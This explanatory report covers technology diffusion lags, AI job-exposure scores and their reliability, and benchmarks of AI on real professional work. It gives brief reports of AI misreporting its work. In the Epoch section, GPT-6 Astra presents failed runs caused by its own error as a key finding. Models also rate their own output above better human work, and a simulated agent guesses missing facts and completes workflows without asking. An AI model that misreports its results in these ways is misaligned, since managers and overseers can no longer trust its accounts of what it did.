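Here *a* reflects how intensively the country uses the technology, and *b* and *c* set the common shape. The last term lets researchers estimate the lag, because it rises quickly just after the technology arrives and then slows. Suppose the records cover 1950 to 1955. If the technology arrived in 1945, the time since its arrival doubles over those five years, and the last logarithm rises by 0.69. If it arrived in 1900, that time grows by only a tenth, and the logarithm rises by 0.10. The researchers choose the lag that best matches how sharply the curve bends.

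Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries. These are some of their averages:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
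| PCs | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

On average, the lag is about 1.1% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, or two thirds shorter over a century. Solar power and electric cars are clear exceptions.

The trend is probably real, but the newest figures make it look steeper than it is. A technology invented in 2009 can't yet have a lag of forty years, and countries it hasn't reached have no lag to include in the average. The 4G data also include everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they use it. And the averages include only the 57% of country-technology pairs for which the method gave a plausible and precise estimate.

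Fink and colleagues found that, among technologies invented before 1990, the newer ones reached developing countries faster, but those countries fell further behind rich countries in how intensively they used them.

### Generative AI against the PC and the internet

Individuals have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the PC or the internet. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, compares the three using national surveys of Americans aged 18 to 64. It measures adoption from the first mass-market product, which the St. Louis Fed's article of the same title dates to August 1981 for the PC, April 1995 for the internet and November 2022 for generative AI. By late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, 45% of these adults used generative AI. PCs took three years to reach 20%, according to VentureBeat's *Generative AI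 adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*.

Generative AI's lead over the PC is much smaller at work. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 28% of workers used it after two years, compared with about 25% for PCs at a similar stage. The study's working-paper version concluded that generative AI had spread through workplaces as fast as the PC, and the published version changed this to faster. Use has since grown more outside work, where people don't need permission. In the year to August 2025, it rose from 36.0% to 48.7% of adults outside work but only from 33.3% to 37.4% at work, according to Quality Digest.

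These comparisons count PC users and chatbot users alike, although using a PC took a larger commitment. Somebody had to buy a PC before a worker could use it in 1984, while anyone with a phone can open a free chatbot account. A worker who asks ChatGPT one question a week counts as a user, but her employer may have invested nothing. Rapid uptake therefore shortens the first part of the wait for productivity gains, but it is weak evidence of how soon firms will reorganise their work, the step that delayed the gains from electricity and computers.

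### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI avoids several of the old delays. It needs no new wiring, because it comes through computers and software that firms already have. Suppliers have to build data centres and find power for them, but customers don't have to wait for data centres of their own. Zhao also reports from the Goldman research that the cost of using AI models has fallen much faster than PC prices did, and that a firm can benefit from AI even if no other firm has it.

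AI may also reduce the cost of reorganising. Most of the extra investment that computers required went into software and databases, and AI has sped up writing software more than any other work. If coding agents make software much cheaper to write, the main remaining cost will be changing what people do.

Reorganising work around a new technology may be as slow as ever. The Wall Street Journal gives the example of an insurer handling a claim for a minor car accident. Most insurers would use AI to speed up the paperwork but keep every layer of review, much as factory owners once attached an electric motor to the old shaft. The larger gain would come from letting AI assess the customer's photographs, approve the claim and pay it almost at once. The insurer would then have to trust the system's decisions, accept liability for its mistakes and take work away from the people who now review claims.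 James Landay, who directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, guesses in the article that such changes will take five to ten years.

David suggested in 1990 that information systems might be harder to replace than factories. A firm's procedures and records don't wear out and need rebuilding as a factory does, so age never forces the firm to redesign them. Competition could force a redesign, since new firms have no old procedures to dismantle.

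Early spending figures suggest a similar wait for AI. Lichtenberg reports that investment in AI hardware is rising faster than ICT investment did at the same stage, while investment in reorganising work is rising more slowly than it did in the 1990s. But official statistics may miss part of the reorganisation. An Atlanta Fed survey implies about $280 billion of AI-related spending on software, training and other intangibles in 2026.

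AI's rapid improvement could shorten or lengthen the delay before it shows up in productivity. A better model may do a whole job that software and staff previously had to share, so the firm has less to redesign. But a manager who expects a much better model next year has a reason to postpone the redesign, because one built around this year's model could soon be obsolete.

### What two cases can establish

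Electricity and computers both spread for many years before they visibly raised national productivity. Weak productivity figures in 2026 are therefore poor evidence that AI doesn't work. But economists study these two technologies because they succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often a promising technology never raises productivity.

Two cases are also too few to give a timetable. The apparent fall from forty years to fifteen depends on counting the computer's start from 1981. Comin's much larger samples show a trend in when technologies arrive, which can be long before they raise productivity. The Goldman estimate uses many industries but covers only one technology. It also measures equipment that industries bought for themselves, while most firms rent AI from a few suppliers and may add little to their own capital.

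The computer's record is more useful as a benchmark. At the pace Peng found for ICT, an industry that began investing seriously in AI in 2025 would not show clear productivity gains until about 2033. If productivity in such industries rises above its past trend well before then, AI is producing gains faster than computers did.

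## Scores of which job tasks AI could do

Acemoglu's estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks came from exposure scores. Economists use these scores in forecasts and employment studies, and governments use them to plan retraining, so it matters whether two teams scoring the same jobs would get the same answer and whether a high score predicts anything.

### How researchers build a score

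Most later scores follow a method from a team based mainly at OpenAI. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, went through four steps:

1. They took a list of tasks. O*NET supplied 19,265, each belonging to one occupation, and 2,087 more general work activities that several occupations can share.
2. They had people and GPT-4 rate the tasks and activities with a rubric.
3. They weighted the tasks. O*NET marks some tasks as core to an occupation and others as supplemental, and the core ones counted double.
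4. They added up the weighted ratings, which gives each occupation a score between 0 and 1.

The rubric asks whether AI could cut the time a task takes by at least half, without the person who receives the work noticing or caring about the difference. There are three possible ratings:

- *No exposure (E0)*: AI would save less than half the time, or would make the work worse.
- *Direct exposure (E1)*: a worker with nothing more than ChatGPT or a similar tool could halve the time.
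- *Exposure with added software (E2)*: the model alone isn't enough, but software that somebody could build on top of it would be. This group includes tasks that need AI to handle images.

If an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, with two directly exposed and four exposed only with added software, its score depends on how those four are counted. The score is 0.2 if they are left out, 0.4 if each counts half, as Eloundou and colleagues prefer, and 0.6 if they count in full. If the two directly exposed tasks were the only core tasks, and core tasks had twice the weight of the others, the scores would be 0.33, 0.50 and 0.67.

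A score of 0.4 doesn't mean that AI can do 40% of the job, because a task on which AI would save 45% of the time counts as zero, and the rubric doesn't measure whether the worker would still be needed.

The share of jobs counted as exposed to AI depends heavily on whether added software is included. In the version of *GPTs are GPTs* that *Science* published in 2024, about 1.8% of jobs have more than half their tasks exposed to a model with a simple interface. Including current and likely future software raises that share to just over 46%.

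The human raters were the researchers and annotators who had reviewed AI outputs for OpenAI, so they knew the models better than the jobs. They also rated most of the general activities without knowing which occupations were involved. One such activity, carrying out financial transactions, covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques in person and an online merchant who does everything on a computer.

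### Older indices based on abilities and patents

Before chatbots, researchers measured exposure using lists of job abilities and the text of patents. Felten and co-authors started from the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. Crowd workers judged how closely each ability was related to applications of AI, and occupations scored high if they depended on abilities closely related to those applications. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the index covers 774 occupations and sets the average at 0, so it can rank jobs but can't give the share of a job that is exposed. Webb compared the text of AI patents with descriptions of tasks. His method doesn't rely on opinions about what AI can do, but a patent shows only what an inventor hoped to protect, and the invention may never have worked well.

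The choice of index can change a study's conclusion. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, Yu (2026) asked whether the jobs most exposed to AI are the unpleasant ones. Exposed jobs had better working conditions on average with both the rubric-based score and the ability-based index. After Yu adjusted for physical demands, required preparation and wages, the association remained clear only with the ability-based index. Even if the two indices had agreed, they would not have confirmed the result independently, because both draw on O*NET.

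### Whether different raters agree

Eloundou and colleagues reported that people and GPT-4 agreed about direct exposure on 80.8% of tasks. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because each rated only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed. Two raters who each picked 15% of the tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time, mostly on tasks that neither picked. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was only 0.22 for direct exposure, and 0.59 for the paper's preferred measure, which gives half weight to tasks that need added software. Agreement was higher for whole occupations, where errors on single tasks partly cancel out.

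Scores from newer models also differ. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had several models apply the 2023 rubric to the same tasks in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* puts the range at 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks. GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50% and Claude 80%, according to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* Yin, Vu and Persico also used the scores to estimate AI's effect on employment in US counties. One model's scores gave a statistically significant negative effect, while another's gave a positive effect too small to distinguish from zero.

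The most thorough test of raters is a British study, *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026). Nine models from three companies rated how exposed 44 general work activities, such as writing long documents, were to AI in each of 25 groups of occupations. The study lowered the threshold for exposure from a 50% time saving to 25%, and asked the models for the probability of each exposure level instead of a single label. It then weighted the ratings by how important 5,784 British workers said each activity was in their own jobs.

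The models ranked jobs in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.92 between any two of them, where 1 would mean an identical order. But their exposure scores differed so widely that the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% with one model to 38% with another. A ranking of jobs from such a study is therefore much more trustworthy than a count of "highly exposed" workers.

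Henseke and colleagues also changed one part of the rating process at a time. In this table, 1 would mean that the ratings matched perfectly apart from a constant difference in level:

| What differed between ratings | Reliability of a single rating |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed | 0.89 to 0.96 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.85 |
| Version of the model (OpenAI) | 0.84 |
| Version of the model (Google) | 0.75 |
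| Company that made the model | 0.76 |

Scores can differ as much between older and newer versions of a model as between companies, so a researcher who compares only the latest models from three companies would miss some of the disagreement. Averaging the scores from all nine models raises reliability from 0.75 to 0.96. But averaging can't remove an error that all nine share, and the models probably learned from many of the same articles about which jobs AI threatens.

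Yin told Northwestern that her models' rankings of jobs barely correlate, which seems to contradict the British result. The rubric may explain part of the difference. When Henseke and colleagues had one model apply both the original rubric and their own, the agreement between the two sets of ratings was only 0.57, lower than between any two of the nine models. With a single label per task, a small difference in judgment can move a task's score from 0 to 0.5 or from 0.5 to 1.

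Two sets of scores can easily rank jobs similarly when the list includes both accountants and roofers. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Its scores for 894 occupations correlate with those of Eloundou and colleagues at about 0.91 or 0.92, whichever of three models does the rating. When physical tasks are left out, the correlation falls to between 0.38 and 0.43. Some disagreement is expected because the two indices measure different things, but most of their agreement evidently came from separating physical work from desk work. A high correlation across all jobs is therefore weak evidence that a score distinguishes between office jobs.

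### How much depends on the weights and the task list

Nobody disputes that some tasks need added software before AI can speed them up. The dispute is about how much they should count. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven openly downloadable models rate 18,796 O*NET tasks with an updated rubric. They then counted the US workers in occupations that score above 0.5, in millions:

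| Weight on tasks that need added software | 2023 scores | New scores | New scores, fitted to Claude usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the 2023 scores, the number of exposed workers rises more than thirteenfold without any change in what AI can do. The new scores are less sensitive because they put fewer tasks in the disputed group. GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks there in 2023, while the newer models put 12% to 24% there. The updated rubric assumes an agent that can already browse the web and use office programs, so some tasks no longer count as needing special software.

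Mouchel and colleagues argue that data can't determine the right weight for exposure through added software, because the choice depends on how much unrealised potential ought to count. Somebody measuring what AI can speed up today would choose zero, while somebody planning for the next decade might choose one. Data can still show how closely people's use of AI has followed each kind of exposure. For most of the nine models, exposure through added software predicted reported AI use in the British survey about a third as strongly as direct exposure did. The estimates are imprecise, and six of the nine are compatible with the usual weight of a half.

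The time-saving threshold has a similar effect. When Henseke and colleagues raised it from 25% to 50%, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the ranking of workers hardly changed.

An occupation's score also depends on which tasks are listed for it. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 job adverts for the UK Civil Service and had eight models estimate how much of each task AI could perform. The exposure score for economists was 0.39 using the tasks in their adverts, 0.53 using O*NET's 13 tasks and 0.61 using the 12 tasks in the international classification of occupations. Differences between tasks within the same role made up 65.3% of the variation in exposure, while profession and grade together explained 4.0%, so a civil servant can learn little about her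 own job from her occupation's score.

Eloundou and colleagues tried weighting tasks by importance and found no significant change in their overall results. They acknowledged, however, that ignoring importance produced some odd scores for individual occupations, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

### Whether scores from different years are comparable

When raters labelled tasks for the 2023 scores, ChatGPT ran on models from the GPT-3.5 family, and direct exposure meant what those models could do alone. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes the results as an empirical foundation of the debate about the future of work, but says they are sometimes cited without the original paper's warnings. Mouchel and colleagues note that employment studies were still using these scores in 2026.

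Running the old rubric again with a new model doesn't solve the problem, because the model doing the rating has changed too. In the British study, the average exposure score from Google's models fell from 0.40 to 0.38 and then to 0.29 over three generations. The average from OpenAI's models rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then returned to 0.35. AI improved greatly over the same period, so using these averages to track its progress would wrongly suggest that it had stalled or declined.

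Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, offer a better way to compare scores across years. They describe each stage of AI capability, have models rate tasks against each description, and explain how other researchers can add stages. If the same model rates every stage, a rise in the scores can't come from a change of rater. The comparison still depends on whether each description accurately captures what AI could do at the time.

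### Evidence instead of a model's prior beliefs

A language model that rates a task without any supporting material relies on its *priors*, the associations it picked up in training. Earlier in 2026 the team behind the worker counts above, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, argued that policymakers shouldn't accept scores made this way. Their case runs as follows:

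1. Exposure scores influence where governments and firms spend money, so other people should be able to check them.
2. A bare label from a model can't be checked, because nothing shows what it was based on.
3. Such labels are also unstable. Raising the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, from 0 to 1 changed more than 20% of them.
4. Researchers can avoid both problems by giving the model evidence, requiring it to explain its rating, and repeating the exercise as AI changes.

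To show that this was practical, they collected about 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts and gave the models relevant passages for each task. They also gave the models facts about the workplace, such as how much the job depends on talking to people face to face. With this material, adjusting the temperature setting changed fewer than 1.6% of labels.

The third point supports their method less than it appears to. A model that reads the same five passages every time will tend to give the same answer, even if the passages are promotional or out of date. Journalists also cover physical work much less than office work, so a job may score low only because no journalist has written about it.

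Five people also compared the two labels directly on 200 tasks where the methods disagreed. The majority preferred the evidence-based label in 70.1% of cases and the other in 24.3%. But the five were the researchers and members of their group, and they agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* finds more mixed support for the same idea. Giving models evidence, workplace facts and a set reasoning procedure cut the average task score from 0.465 to 0.311, and the number of workers above 0.5 from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. The scores for whole occupations then matched Claude usage more closely, but the models got no better at identifying the individual tasks for which people use Claude. So far, the claim that evidence makes scores more accurate has only partial support, though the argument for scores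 that others can inspect and update doesn't depend on this result.

### Whether the scores predict who uses AI

Raters could all agree and still be wrong, so researchers also compare scores with what people do. The British survey asked workers whether they used software with artificial intelligence. Henseke and colleagues found that, within the same broad class of occupation, workers three quarters of the way up the exposure ranking were 22.6 percentage points more likely to report using AI than workers a quarter of the way up.

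People in highly exposed jobs also use more software of other kinds, which could explain the link between exposure and AI use. Accounting for each worker's use of information-sharing technology, decision-support software and automated machinery reduced the gap from 22.6 to 14.9 points, so about a third of the original link reflected digital work in general. The remaining link held for all nine raters, and the index still predicted AI use after the researchers controlled for nine other exposure measures.

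The timing also fits. Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, reported use in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose from 31% to 47%, while in the least exposed fifth it stayed below 10%. Still, workers' reports and models' scores may both reflect the same public claims about which jobs suit AI. A worker who has read that AI helps with analysis may be more likely to call her analysis software AI.

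Records of what people ask Claude to do avoid that problem, and some researchers now build exposure scores from them. Within each occupation group in the British study, activities with higher exposure ratings also accounted for more Claude conversations, whichever of the nine models supplied the ratings. But the match was loose. On average, an activity ranked ten percentile points higher for exposure ranked only about five points higher for Claude traffic.

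Mouchel and colleagues ran a harder test, which measured how often a score ranked a randomly chosen task with recorded Claude usage above a randomly chosen task without it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 2023 scores were right 77% of the time, but the test favoured them, because Anthropic's measure of usage counts a task only if the 2023 scores had already rated it as exposed. Among those exposed tasks alone, the 2023 scores were right 54% of the time and the new scores 64% to 67%. The new scores did better at the easier task of telling physical tasks from non-physical ones, where they were right about 87% to 92% of the time.

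A score can be right even if it doesn't match usage. Only 7.6% of the tasks had enough Claude traffic to count as used, and people may use another company's AI or specialised software for the others, as many lawyers do. The version of the new scores fitted to Claude usage gave no exposure to 23.6% of the tasks that people do use Claude for, but those scores aren't necessarily wrong either. Most of these tasks involve some drafting or paperwork within a job that mainly consists of other work. The rubric requires AI to halve the time the whole task takes, and AI can be worth using for the paperwork without saving that much time.

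Scores that predict who uses AI don't necessarily predict who will lose work. A worker who finishes half her tasks in half the time might produce more, take on other duties or lose her job, and the rubric doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. High scores are also strongly correlated with other features of a job. Across British occupations, the correlation between exposure and the share of people who work mainly from home is 0.82, so a change in demand for remote workers can look like an effect of AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes a similar point in its title, and Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* warns that most studies linking exposure to employment can't separate the effects of AI from those of everything else in the economy.

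## Tests of AI on real pieces of work

Exposure scores are opinions about what AI could do, which researchers can check by giving AI systems real work and judging the results. These tests help assess the idea that people feel AI's impact only once it handles real tasks well. That idea can explain today's modest effects only if AI still does many real tasks badly. The best models now often match professionals at producing a self-contained report or spreadsheet, but they still fall short on tasks that require judgement or have to meet one organisation's standards.

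### How researchers build and grade these tests

Most of the tests follow the same steps:

1. Researchers choose the occupations or kinds of project to cover.
2. Professionals supply tasks from their own work, with the files a worker would need and usually a finished example.
3. An AI system attempts each task, normally once and without help.
4. Experts, or another AI model, judge the results.

The score can depend heavily on the method of judging. Suppose an AI writes a well-presented financial report that meets nine of the ten criteria an accountant would check, but gets one total wrong. A grader who counts criteria gives it 90%. A grader who compares it with an accountant's plainer report, without knowing which is which, may prefer the AI's version. If the test is whether a client would accept the report, it scores zero when the client needs the right total.

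### GDPval

OpenAI released GDPval, its test of professional work, in September 2025. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* as 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations with the highest total pay, leaving out mainly physical ones. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks and produced a finished piece of work for each, such as a document, spreadsheet or set of slides.

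Another expert in the same occupation then compares the AI's version with the professional's, without knowing which is which, and either picks the better one or declares a tie. In the first round, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, and its GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026. Ties count in the AI's favour, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50%.

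Hiring experts is slow and expensive, so OpenAI also built an automated grader. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, so it can replace an expert almost as well as a second expert could. Disagreement among experts matters less when results are averaged over hundreds of tasks, as long as the errors don't favour one side.

A high GDPval score doesn't show that an AI can do the whole job. The professional who wrote the task had already decided what needed doing, found the files and described the result, which is a large part of the work in many jobs. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. A lawyer who prefers the AI's memo four times out of five may refuse to use the AI if the fifth memo cites a case that doesn't exist.

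In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields by their share of GDP. They argue that AI's impact is very uneven and that many tasks already aren't worth the price of a model like Claude Fable 5.2. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and law, and leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to follow the most advanced models, but GDPval's broader selection is more useful for judging whether ordinary workers should be noticing AI. The point about price applies to both kinds of test.

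### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. It consists of 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, product design and video animation. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the whole project. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

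In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 succeeded on four (1.7%). Nearly half of the failures were below professional quality, and more than a third were incomplete.

The first GDPval and Remote Labor Index results, 47.6% and 2.5%, came from models of about the same age, so the difference must be mostly due to the tests. Somerstep and colleagues attribute part of it to each team creating its own tasks. The pass mark and the type of work probably matter more. Many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are long and involve video, sound or three-dimensional models, and one unusable file can make an otherwise good project fail.

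The 2.5% figure is out of date, but people still use it. A reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares it with scores from October 2026, although the agents that produced the two results are a year apart.

Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, ran a similar test on 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed to their clients' satisfaction. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and marked some as critical. An agent that missed any critical criterion failed the job. The article describes these jobs as the most favourable kind of work for automation, so agents would probably do worse on work that nobody has defined clearly enough to hand to an outsider.

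### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on software tasks, records how often a model succeeds at each one, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The model's *time horizon* is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. In February 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, but the plausible range was 6 to 98 hours because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks. The estimate applies to software tasks. Few firms would leave a tool unsupervised if it failed half the time, and the horizon is much shorter at higher success rates.

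### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to automate work that its own staff do every week. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, made the first attempt in February 2026 and described it in *How close is AI to taking my job*. He counted a task as complete only if the result was good enough for him to want to use it, and AI failed every task he tried. One task was to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. The AI transferred some of the text to the first site but made a mess of the footnotes. Ho estimated a 10% chance that an AI could do the whole task by the end of 2026, rising to 50% by mid-2028.

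Epoch ran a larger test in October, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and planning research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

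Hong and colleagues graded the work with the criteria they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models may be meeting the easier criteria, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. For example, the models came up with promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

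The remaining errors can be serious. In one case, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the write-up could easily have believed it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

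The tests differ most in what they count as success:

| Test | What counts as success | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | An expert rates the AI's version at least as good as a professional's | 83% of comparisons | March 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | A reasonable client would accept the project | 2.5% of projects | October 2025 |
| Epoch AI | The work meets every criterion for an employee | No tasks, with 82% of criteria met on average | November 2026 |

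The two leading models roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, so the 17-point gap between them suggests that those benchmarks are a poor guide to this kind of work. But the gap may not carry over to other kinds of work. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx but find it weak at software engineering. A firm can't safely assume that the top model on either test will be the best at its own tasks.

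Hong also reports that the models ranked their own output above better work by people. This is a problem for firms that hope to save money by having a model check its own work, and for tests graded by models.

Hong and colleagues suggest their results may explain AI's small economic impact. If 65% isn't good enough, people have to find and fix the mistakes, and little changes until a model can do a task to the full standard. Making basic charts has already reached that point. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on its first try, so Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is a clear case of AI being used once it was able to do the task, although Epoch is a small organisation that studies AI and has fewer obstacles to adopting it than a bank would.

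Epoch also removed the chart task from the test. Its finding that models fail every task therefore depends partly on which tasks it keeps. If Epoch continues to remove tasks that models master, the number of passes could stay at zero while AI takes over more of the work. We also can't infer from the result how often models would meet the standards of an insurer or a school, because the test has so few tasks and they all come from one organisation that does mostly research.

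Steady improvement in AI could feel abrupt to workers if employers hand over a task only when AI meets the full standard, just as it can with reliability over many steps. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) contrast sudden surges of ability on small sets of tasks with gradual improvement across many. They are testing both possibilities by having workers evaluate AI on more than 3,000 tasks.

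### The Open Source Economic Index

Epoch's test covers capability but not use across the economy. Somerstep and colleagues measure both in their Open Source Economic Index, using O*NET tasks for each so they can compare the two.

To measure use, the researchers took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats by people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for their data. They used a language model to identify 789,768 work-related chats in English, and their software matched each one with up to three O*NET tasks. Only 0.4% of occupations showed AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks. An earlier Anthropic study of Claude conversations had found about 4%.

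For capability, they chose nine occupations that appear often in the chats and built nearly 5,000 test scenarios. In one, a human resources specialist asks an agent to arrange a programming test for an employee. The agent has to:

1. find her in the staff database;
2. check that she has a day of training leave left;
3. write a question and build a quiz from it;
4. schedule the test for the right date and return its web address.

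The agent ran on Kimi-k2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download. It followed the intended steps well, with an average score of 4.08 out of 5, but got only about 60% of the required software commands right. It averaged 3.7 out of 5 for basing its statements on what the software had returned. It scored highly on every measure in only a few scenarios.

Across the nine occupations, the researchers then compared the share of scenarios in which the agent followed the whole workflow perfectly with the share whose O*NET tasks appeared at least four times in the chats. The second share, their measure of use, was lower, and they concluded that adoption lags behind what AI can do.

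This supports the view that organisations, not the models, limit how fast AI spreads. The true gap could be larger than the one in the study, for two reasons. The nine occupations were common in the chats, so the gap appeared even where people use AI relatively often. Kimi-k2.5 is also weaker than the best models of late 2026, which would presumably complete more of the scenarios.

However, the measure of capability is lenient, because a perfect workflow score requires only the right tools in the right order. The researchers grade the details of each command separately. An agent could follow every step in the programming test scenario and still book the test for the wrong day. If a scenario counted only when every command was also correct, the gap would shrink and might disappear.

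The measure of use is also rather arbitrary, because it depends on how many chats the researchers had. With ten times as many, more tasks would reach the threshold of four, even if nobody used AI more. Many of the chats involve older models, going back to GPT-3.5, so the study compares past use with recent ability. WildChat users were also typing into a chat window, so they couldn't have asked the AI to book a test in their employer's database.

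The scenarios may also be much easier than the jobs they represent. Kimi wrote the requests, attempted them and simulated the software, so the agent never had to deal with an expired password or two employees with the same name. The researchers made versions that left out key facts to test whether the agent would ask a simulated user for them. Most often it asked for only some of what it needed, yet it frequently completed the workflow anyway. In a real office, guessing which manager should conduct an interview would be a mistake, even if the agent sent the invitation correctly.

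The agent also couldn't use most workplace software, because the special links that connected it to programs covered at most about a third of the software categories that O*NET lists. The scenarios left out editing slides and PDF files, so they couldn't test the agent on the finished documents that many office workers produce.

Newer agents may need fewer special links to software because they can operate ordinary programs on a screen, as people do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Agents are getting faster and more accurate at the practical side of office work, though they still fail more than a quarter of the test.

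Slow adoption could explain Somerstep and colleagues' results, but several other explanations fit them equally well. A more convincing study would follow workers who already have a capable agent inside their employer's systems and record which tasks they give it, out of those it can do.

### What these tests leave out

Even a perfect score on a realistic test would show competence in only part of most jobs. Mollick (2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*) considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He adds that this standard excludes dealing with the physical world and with other people, and that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs. He also finds the remaining weaknesses harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. They are probably also harder for a busy manager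 to spot.

Tests also supply most of the context, such as a brief describing what the client wants. In ordinary work, an employee often has to work out that her manager's request isn't quite what the manager needs. She may also know that one customer hates long emails, or that last year's figures use a different definition. Epoch gave its models the background information a new employee would have, but its human staff have built up far more.

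The cost of checking doesn't appear in a score either, and it can decide whether AI is worth using. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, checking an AI's attempt takes two, and she has to do the whole task herself if the attempt is no good. With a success rate of 50%, she spends an average of seven hours per task: two on checking, plus half of ten. She saves three hours even though the AI fails half the time. In general, trying the AI first saves time if:

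success rate > checking time / time to do the task herself

In this example the AI has to succeed more than 20% of the time, or more than 60% if checking takes six hours. This weakens the argument that AI will have little effect until it meets the full standard, since a much less reliable tool can still be worth using when errors are easy to see, as they often are in code. People Managing People considers the human effort needed to finish the agents' jobs a more useful result of Upwork's test than the number of jobs the agents completed.

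The formula assumes that the person checking the AI's work catches every mistake. Someone is responsible for any that are missed. An auditor who signs a company's accounts is liable for them no matter who prepared the figures, so she may have to check everything again even if the AI is usually right. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the auditor is still liable for those that remain, and her professional rules may require the full check anyway.

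Much work depends on other people's cooperation. In the Open Source Economic Index, the simulated user answered the agent's questions immediately. A real colleague may take three days, give an incomplete answer or refuse. A supplier may also reject a lower price even if the email asking for it is well written.

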